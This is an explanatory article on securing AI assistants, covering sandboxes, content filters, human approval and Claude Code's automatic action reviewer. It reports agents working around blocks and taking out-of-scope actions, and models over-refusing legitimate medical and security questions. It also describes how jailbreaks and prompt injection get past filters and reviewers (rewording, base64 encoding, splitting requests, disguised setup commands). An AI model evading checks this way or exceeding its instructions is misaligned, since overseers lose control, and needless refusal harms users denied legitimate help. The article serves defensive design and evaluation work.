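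The suspension makes testing less realistic. Anthropic had left access on in some evaluations to grade Claude on real-world tasks. A test can use copies of websites instead, but whoever builds the copy has to anticipate each obstacle, and probably wouldn't include a neglected server or a form that reaches a real police department. If Claude misbehaves only when it meets such things, it may first do so in a customer's session, so the suspension could leave website owners more exposed to the finished product even though it protects them from Anthropic's tests.

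A company testing its own agent could compromise between replica and live sites by using cached copies of real pages, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does. The agent could then read real content without submitting anything. Testing booking or form-filling would still require a replica or a live site whose owner has agreed to take part.

The link-shortening case is also a warning that limits can encourage workarounds. Anthropic has found that agents often look for another route when they cannot complete a task, so it asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable. Builders need to check, in the same way, that an assistant can do its job within the limits they set. If they block an address that the assistant needs, it may try to get around the block, so the block can cause the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

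### Choosing a boundary from the possible damage

A builder can choose a boundary by assuming that a hostile person controls the code and asking what that person could read, change and contact. A boundary chosen this way also protects against careless users and mistakes by the model. Code can leak data only if it can both read the data and send it somewhere, so the builder should consider every readable file together with every reachable destination. The builder should also consider everything an account holder can do at each destination, including uploading files to a different account.

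Suppose a company wants its email assistant to take on three jobs that require running code.

| Job | What the code needs | Worst result inside the boundary | A reasonable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a supplier's spreadsheet into calendar entries | One file, no network | Wrong delivery dates | A fresh container for each file, with no network; the user sees the dates beside the original |
| Sort a folder of invoices on the user's computer | That folder, no network | Invoices overwritten or misfiled | A virtual machine that shares only that folder, without permission to delete, plus a backup |
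| Repair the company's ordering software | The source code, a site for downloading software packages, one GitHub branch | Stolen source code, or a harmful change that goes live | A virtual machine with the GitHub token in an outside proxy; a developer reviews the change before it runs |

Replacing a container with a virtual machine makes escape less likely but doesn't change the third column. Code with permission to overwrite invoices can ruin them in either environment. If the worst result is unacceptable, the builder has to remove the code's access to a file, credential or network destination, or make the damage reversible, as the backup does.

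The choice also depends on who will handle exceptions. Developers can often judge whether a blocked command should run, so a sandbox that prompts them for approval may suit them. If the users are office workers, an administrator should set limits that users can't override with a click. The company's security team should review the design before release, since the team may be unable to monitor what happens inside the sandbox.

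The builder then has to test the boundary from inside, because a product can start normally without the intended limits. Anthropic's sandbox software will start without a settings file, using strict defaults, so the builder's own rules may not be in force even when it starts without errors. A short test program can try to open a file outside the permitted folder, contact an address that isn't on the list, look up an address through DNS, and upload a harmless file to a permitted service under another account. Anthropic also asks its testing partners to have the model itself look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access, and to stop and report if it finds one.

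These tests need repeating whenever the configuration changes. Another useful test is to run an ordinary task with something missing. If the builder removes the supplier's spreadsheet and then asks for the delivery dates, the assistant should reply that it can't find the file, and the logs should contain no attempts to get the dates elsewhere.

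## Setting filters on inputs and outputs

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an email assistant's code can reach, but it can't stop the assistant from writing harmful text, such as a threat that a user wants to send to a colleague. Builders use filters for cases like this. Any filter that has to judge meaning will sometimes miss harmful text and sometimes block harmless text, and the builder has to decide which mistake to make more often.

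### What a filter can check, and how

Filters in an email assistant can check four things: the user's request, the text the assistant retrieves, the model's draft, and the action it proposes. A filter on the request can block it before the model does any work, but can only predict what the answer would contain. A filter on the draft checks the actual words, but only after the model has started writing. A filter on the send tool can use the most specific information, including the recipient, but by then the assistant may have taken several other steps.

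The simplest filter is a rule, such as a list of banned words or a limit on payments. Rules are fast and predictable, but a word list cannot distinguish a threat from a joke. A small classifier, which is a model trained to label or score text for harm, can take context into account if its training examples covered similar cases. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the policy in its instructions. The builder can change the policy by editing those instructions, but every decision needs at least one full model call.

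*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed all three kinds of filter in a simulated home where a language model plans a robot's actions. Filters that used only rules added almost no time per task, and small classifiers added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Filters that called a general-purpose model added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds.

### How a threshold trades one mistake for another

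Many classifiers give each text a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a filter gives 0.9 to an open threat, 0.6 to a nurse's question about overdoses and 0.4 to a disguised request for a poison. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks the threat and the nurse's question but misses the disguised request. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lets the nurse's question through, and lowering it to 0.3 catches the disguised request. No threshold gets all three right, because the nurse's harmless question scores higher than the disguised request, and only a better classifier can fix that.

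Real filters differ widely in the errors they tend to make. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's ShieldGemma models had much higher false positive rates than miss rates, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's open-weight filter had higher miss rates than false positive rates. These are different models, so the threshold is probably not the only reason.

### Why most alarms can be false

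A filter with low error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- correct alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are correct = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 336 hours to find the 95 harmful messages. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,500.

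Tests can hide this problem because they usually contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. Wu and colleagues tested filters on a set of prompts, 57% of which were unsafe. One filter, PolyGuard-8B, wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe prompts and missed 9.58% of the unsafe ones, so about 92% of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates on the million messages above, only about 0.1% of its alarms would be correct.

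A builder can accept many false alarms from a filter if an alarm only triggers a second check, but not if an alarm deletes a message or suspends an account.

Errors also accumulate when an agent's every step passes through a filter. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps and any block ends the task, the share of harmless 20-step tasks that it stops is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

This assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because an unusual project name that triggers the filter once may trigger it at every step. If the same 1% of tasks caused all the errors, the filter would stop only that 1%. If no task ever had more than one error, it would stop 20%. With independent errors, the builder would need a false-block rate of about 0.05% per step to stop only 1% of tasks. At the 0.4% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's action classifier,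 the filter would stop 7.7%.

### Results from current filters

Wu and colleagues published TRACE in August 2026. They took 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, the unsafe ones from a collection of attacks and the safe ones from real chatbot conversations. Four models answered them, including two whose tendency to refuse had been suppressed. Three other models labelled each prompt, answer and reasoning trace (the working a model writes before its answer). People reviewed the items for which the labelling models could not quote valid evidence.

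Wu and colleagues tested 18 filters on this material, and reasoning traces were the hardest to judge for 14 of them. The most balanced filter on traces missed 13.65% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 15.77% of the safe ones. Builders who show users a model's reasoning should filter it separately from the answer, because a model can describe how to do something dangerous in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer.

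In the robot study, from October 2026, Wang and colleagues put the same filters at different points in one agent. They used 300 safe household instructions and 300 unsafe ones, which they disguised with five kinds of attack. GPT-4o planned the robot's actions.

| Filter and what it checks | Attacks it never interrupted | Unsafe instructions that ended in harm | Safe instructions it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
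| No filter | – | 47.74% | – |
| Llama Guard, the request | 40.00% | 20.10% | 2.68% |
| Llama Guard, the request and a camera image | 54.46% | 28.55% | 1.67% |
| Llama Guard, the plan | 44.42% | 21.18% | 21.67% |
| Llama Guard, the plan and a camera image | 66.11% | 34.11% | 11.71% |
| AgentSpec (rules), each action | 80.47% | 35.55% | 3.36% |
| RoboSafe (rules written by an LLM), each action | 7.24% | 5.75% | 91.00% |

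When Llama Guard checked the robot's plan instead of the request, it blocked eight times as many safe instructions but caught no more attacks. One likely reason is that a list of steps, such as picking up a knife, lacks the context that made the request obviously harmless. Adding a camera image reduced false positives, but more attacks got through, perhaps because most of the image showed ordinary household objects. RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but the robot completed only 11.33% of safe tasks with it, compared with 64.77% without a filter.

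A low false positive rate can also mean that a filter does very little. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three filters on encrypted prompts, and the filters' decisions matched those of the unencrypted versions 99.7% of the time. Llama Guard 3 rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts (1.83%), while JBShield rejected one and GradSafe rejected three. But Llama Guard 3 let through an average of 38.7% of attacks, compared with 77.0% for JBShield and 62.3% for GradSafe. JBShield did not reduce the rate of successful attacks, because the attacks it stopped would have failed anyway.

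### What Anthropic's first classifiers cost

Companies rarely publish the drawbacks of a filter in a real product, but Anthropic has done so for its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write training examples from this list, then trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

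After each token the model writes, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if that estimate passes the threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, though they may see the beginning of one that the filter later stops.

The prototype withstood an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted topics, used a smaller model and reset the thresholds. They first set limits on how many harmless prompts the system could refuse, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This order makes sense for other builders too, because they have to decide in advance how many wrong refusals they will accept.

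The new version blocked 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, that version covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader list of topics, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The extra refusals were also more noticeable for chemistry questions, so an average over all users understates the effect on chemists.

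### Who gets blocked by mistake

Wrong refusals mostly affect people whose ordinary work or speech resembles something dangerous. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The model also refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases on RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases from lists of symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of the RareBench cases and at most 0.4% of the exam questions.

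Difficulty does not explain these refusals. Fable 5 was correct on 96.6% of the exam questions it answered, and for most of those it refused, all three other models answered correctly. Basic science accounted for 92.3% of the refused exam questions but 45.1% of the answered ones. Okonkwo and colleagues infer that something was blocking the model's output, since some refused responses in another test contained substantial clinical reasoning. Their results describe the service that summer, and Anthropic may have adjusted it since.

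People who defend computer networks have a similar problem because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an authorised competition in network defence and found that models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for similar requests without them. These refusals came from the models, but a filter that relies on those words would make the same mistake. Some filters have become better at avoiding it. The one described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a student asking how not to "bomb" a test.

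A filter's accuracy can also depend on dialect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used classifier scored African-American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on five English dialects, including Indian and Jamaican English. One filter flagged too many harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's caught too few of the toxic ones. Speakers of the same dialect can therefore get more wrong refusals from one product and less protection from another.

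Some of the apparent bias comes from the tests used to measure it. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people used reclaimed slurs, which the test did not include for every group.

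This mainly changes the remedy. Someone who uses a reclaimed slur among friends still gets blocked, but the builder needs to fix how the filter handles the word, which balancing scores between groups would not do. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that vocabulary strongly influences filters. It measured agreement between three modern filters and a plain list of banned sexual words, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two filters scored about 0.50 and the third 0.25. Earlier research found that such lists remove harmless writing by gay people and sex educators.

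### Rewording, delay and attacks on the filter

Rewording a blocked question may not get it answered. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical role from their rare-disease prompts and resubmitted all 1,115 refused cases, Fable 5 answered only 104. Users who remain blocked would have to give up or go elsewhere. A builder can estimate how often this happens by counting sessions that end soon after a block.

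Attackers have more reason to keep rewording their requests than honest users do. In Anthropic's tests, one of the two main ways to get past the prototype was to replace alarming words with innocent ones. A filter that relies too much on vocabulary may therefore block a network defender who writes "exploit" but miss an attacker who has learned to avoid the word.

A filter can also slow the product down. With RoboSafe, the robot's tasks took on average 4.45 times as long as without a filter. Small classifiers barely changed the total time, partly because a blocked task ends early.

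Attackers can also fool a filter that is based on a model. On TRACE's ordinary mix of prompts, PolyGuard-8B had an F1 score of 91.17%, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught. The score fell to 4.60% when attackers encoded their prompts, for instance in base64. Attackers can also spread a request over several messages. In tests by Min and colleagues, Llama Guard let through 98.5% of such attacks.

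The software around a filter can fail even if the filter classifies messages correctly. During Anthropic's tests, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Builders also need to decide what happens if the filter crashes or receives more traffic than it can handle. If messages then pass unchecked, an attacker can try to overload the filter to get around it, but if messages are blocked, the same attack shuts down the assistant for everyone.

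### Checking answers in context and escalating doubtful cases

Filtering answers instead of prompts might spare the student who mentions a "bomb", since the answer would be about studying, but the 18 filters in TRACE were less accurate on answers (average F1 of 70.53%) than on prompts (75.75%). Some answers also can't be judged without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not processed the prompt.

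Their solution is an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. It takes more compute because a larger model has to process every answer. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first stage that screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. A false alarm in the first stage then uses some extra computing time instead of causing a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reuses the protected model's internal activations. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combined the scores from both stages to make a decision.

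| System | Computing cost compared with the first row | Real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The 3.5% is a share of the older filters' compute, so it is not comparable with the 23.7% that the first Constitutional Classifiers added to the model's compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design, in the first row, refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement seems to come from something other than the new design. The vulnerability rates are also rough, because testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system and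 13 in the first, and the target questions changed between some of the tests.

Even so, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals in 1,000,000 messages. If the filter still caught 95 of the 100 harmful messages, 19% of its refusals would be correct, compared with under 1% in the earlier calculation.

Escalation has its own weaknesses. The second stage never checks anything that the first one misses. An attacker could also flood the system with messages designed to look suspicious, so the builder needs spare capacity in the second stage. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so if a builder used it alone to save money, scientists would receive many of the mistaken refusals.

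Another option is to send each conversation to a filter that specialises in one kind of harm. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. It was barely better than the best single filter at separating safe from unsafe text, with an F1 score of 91.48% against 91.38%, but it did better at naming the type of harm in data from unfamiliar sources. The main advantage is probably that a builder can add a filter for a new threat without retraining the others, although a conversation sent to the wrong filter may go through unchecked.

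### Narrower rules, fallbacks and appeals

Some wrong refusals come from the policy itself, and no classifier can correct those. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue against banning whole topics or relying on the user's stated intent. They would judge a security request by how much it contributes to an attack, how much damage that attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to list permitted topics, such as school chemistry and common medicines, alongside forbidden ones. Someone has to write these distinctions and keep them up to date, and attackers will try to make their requests look like permitted ones.

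When a filter raises an alarm, a product can also respond with something more useful than a refusal. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* that a generic refusal is not enough when a person needs safe medical advice, and may be worse for someone in distress. In the robot study, a filter called RoboGuard sent rejected plans back to the planner for another try. Only 23.85% of unsafe instructions ended in harm, although the filter never intervened in 82.05% of them. However, tasks took 2.77 times as long.

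Appeals let people correct the filter's mistakes, and each successful one gives the builder an example for retraining. But they are too slow for a nurse who needs an answer immediately, and they take staff time. If one in 20 of the 9,999 wrongly flagged messages led to an appeal and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 83 hours. Reviewers also can't rely on the filter's explanations, because even the best explanations in TRACE overlapped very little with the text that made an item unsafe. They need the original message, so the company has to store it, which brings back the privacy risk of keeping full transcripts.

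A fallback to a second model is faster. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers when a filter blocks a query to Fable 5. But in all 1,945 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded through Anthropic's API, the system still listed Fable 5 as the model, and no substitute answer arrived. A builder who relies on a fallback should test it by sending a few harmless questions that the filter is known to block and checking that an answer comes back.

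## Deciding which actions a person must approve

An application can ask the user to approve a doubtful action instead of blocking it. The email assistant might show her a draft reply to a supplier and wait for her to click "send". This protects her only if she can recognise a bad action and is still paying attention when one appears. Most of the evidence on both points comes from coding agents, and much of it is discouraging.

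### What the reviewer has to know

Asking the user helps mainly because she knows things the assistant doesn't. If the company deals with two people called Martin, and nothing in her request or mailbox shows which one she means, she may be the only one who can catch a reply to the wrong Martin.

A person approving an action needs to know what it will do, but the approval request may not show this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

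Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example of a command that a reviewer can't judge from its text alone. A user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", which runs instructions stored in the project. In one project those instructions delete only the build folder, but in another they delete the source code and its history.

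The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox before anyone approves it. A language model acting as approver then receives a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the network connections attempted. If the approver blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state. The tests used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged files, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. The report reduced the share of harmless tasks that the approver blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, and with it the approver stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. The approver in these tests was a model, but a person who sees only the command also lacks the information in the report.

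For an email, the equivalent of Caper's report is the complete message, with the recipient's full address, the attachments and any non-printing characters made visible. The software can't send the message as a trial, because restoring the sandbox would not unsend it.

Even well-informed reviewers may disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether 125 agent actions were risky. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company therefore has to decide some cases in advance, such as whether the assistant may send a price list to an existing customer.

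### Steps, plans, data and finished results

The assistant can ask for approval at different points, and each lets the user catch different mistakes.

| What the user approves | Example | What she can catch | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step | Send this reply to this address | A wrong recipient or wrong text | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| A plan | Find regular collaborators, then tell them about the holiday | A misunderstood request, before any work starts | False information that enters later |
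| A data source | Follow the instructions in this email (an endorsement, as in Prudentia) | A sender she does not trust | A hostile line buried in the text |
| A finished result | A folder of sorted invoices | Mistakes she can see | Side effects that left no trace in the folder |

Most released products that ask for approval do so one command at a time. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), these requests tend to show the least information, often just the raw command on a single line.

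Users appear to examine plans much more closely than individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of permission requests. A plan is usually in plain language and arrives before any work has started, so rejecting it is an easy way to ask for a different approach. Many of the rejections were probably about preferences rather than danger. Even so, users could hardly reject so many plans without reading them.

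Approving a finished result works badly if the fault is hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that did not reveal them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it delivers. Similarly, an assistant could sort every invoice correctly but email copies to a stranger, so checking the sorted invoices can't replace limits on what the assistant does while it works.

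### How Claude Code moved away from asking

Claude Code at first relied on users to approve risky actions, but they soon developed approval fatigue. A sandbox later removed most of the requests. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were harmful. The rules that users wrote to avoid requests are better evidence. They show that asking for approval led many users to remove the protection it was meant to provide. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive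 sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. This kind of supervision depends on the user noticing problems, which becomes harder as commands get longer and more agents run at once.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22 Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would make the same change a week later. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for current versions of Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan. Users can switch back to manual approval, and an administrator can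 turn auto mode off for a whole company.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study but were not told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

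The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused only 6 that it had allowed. Auto mode let 116 commands through, so a tester checking them would have caught about 5% of its misses.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the late group may also have included more careless people from the start, because testers who click through quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner. The early figure is arguably more worrying, since even fresh reviewers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

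The testers weren't working on their own project and had no files or customers to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The classifier is less reliable on vague cases, but these commands were clearly dangerous, which probably improved its result. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product that did better in it. The 89% doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and Anthropic's announcement gives no false positive rate for auto mode in this study.

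Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, and people who did riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

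Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would also like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

### People who expected threats did better

The average player of a browser game caught about 66% of threats, compared with the testers' 13.6%. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and lose points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command. The 66% figure comes from *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), which analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays.

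About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to expect some. In ordinary work, threats are rare and come without warning. This probably explains part of the gap, though the commands, people and incentives also differed. The testers' situation was closer to an office worker's, but the testers had less at stake.

The game is more useful for comparing kinds of threat. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35.0% of commands that read stored credentials. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which runs a script saved in the project, approving it 64.7% of the time. The log just above the request showed that the script sent data to an outside address, but displaying the right information doesn't help if people have no reason to look at it.

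Being more suspicious also led players to block safe commands. Just over 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one safe command in five. Players blocked one harmless command, which clears out a build folder, 45% of the time.

The closest evidence for an email assistant comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people who did not work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. One group decided whether to approve each action, another decided only on actions that a model had flagged, and the third first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending,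 deleting and reading private information.

| Method | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approve what the model flags | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Flagging an action therefore did little good unless the user also recognised the problem.

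The rules worked worst because people seldom used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It isn't clear why this group was so permissive. Yan added participants to it after random assignment had ended, so it may have differed from the other groups.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. But 35% of the group let it read private messages, which is harder to explain as a convenience.

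### How the automatic reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens to an action before it runs:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder. Users' own narrow rules still apply, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that first answers only whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
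3. If it would block the action, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The second stage greatly reduces unnecessary blocks. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

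The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But this also hides facts the classifier might need. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

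In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### Miss rates from 5.7% to 81%

Published miss rates for auto mode vary enormously, mostly because the test sets do.

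| Test set | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions by Apollo Research, a safety company | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier |
| One clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 24 out-of-scope actions from deliberately ambiguous tasks, November 2026 | 54% |
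| Actions from the same set of ambiguous tasks, April 2026 | 81.0% overall; 70.3% of those the classifier saw |

The 17% figure is closest to everyday use, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The two highest rates come from 128 tasks that involve running software systems, such as deleting old files or restarting services. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately left the limits of each request unclear. It found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. When the usual command was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file.

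*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on the same tasks. The automatic reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old test files but did not say whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but a reviewer approved deleting a colleague's.

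No reviewer could have known that rule from the request. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that did not appear in the user's words or any tool's output. The miss rates therefore make the reviewers' judgement look worse than it was, but they fairly reflect what can happen to a user who gives vague instructions.

When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the reviewer did not always give the same answer twice.) The other two products also improved. The agents behaved better too. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action.

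The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions often won't be. Still, this suggests a simple improvement for the email assistant. If a user asks it to cancel her meetings with an agency, it could first ask whether that includes meetings a colleague organised. This may do more good than asking her to approve each cancellation.

Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer in one run approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but of medium risk, usually because their effects seemed small or reversible. Builders who want a firm limit should use ordinary software to enforce it.

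Auto mode looks strongest against prompt injection, but the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, and attacks developed against the newer ones might succeed more often.

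### A shared blind spot and an absent supervisor

Human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, so a command that one developer wrongly approves may alarm a colleague, who can warn everyone else. Users of auto mode share a classifier, so a command that gets past it in one company has a good chance of getting past it in others. An attacker can also buy a subscription and test commands in private until one gets past the classifier.

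Willison describes a possible attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the tests, and that tool steals data. The command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison can't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. In Caper's tests, which hid damage inside tools in much the same way, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode. Those tests used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the figure may not hold for the real product, but it is still difficult to judge a command by its text.

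Sharing a classifier also means that one correction can protect every user, which would be far faster than training each of them to recognise the same attacks. After Apollo Research reported its successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. On new attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

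The other difference is that people may stop watching once they no longer have to approve anything. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they do not practise, even though handling a failure takes more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training operators.

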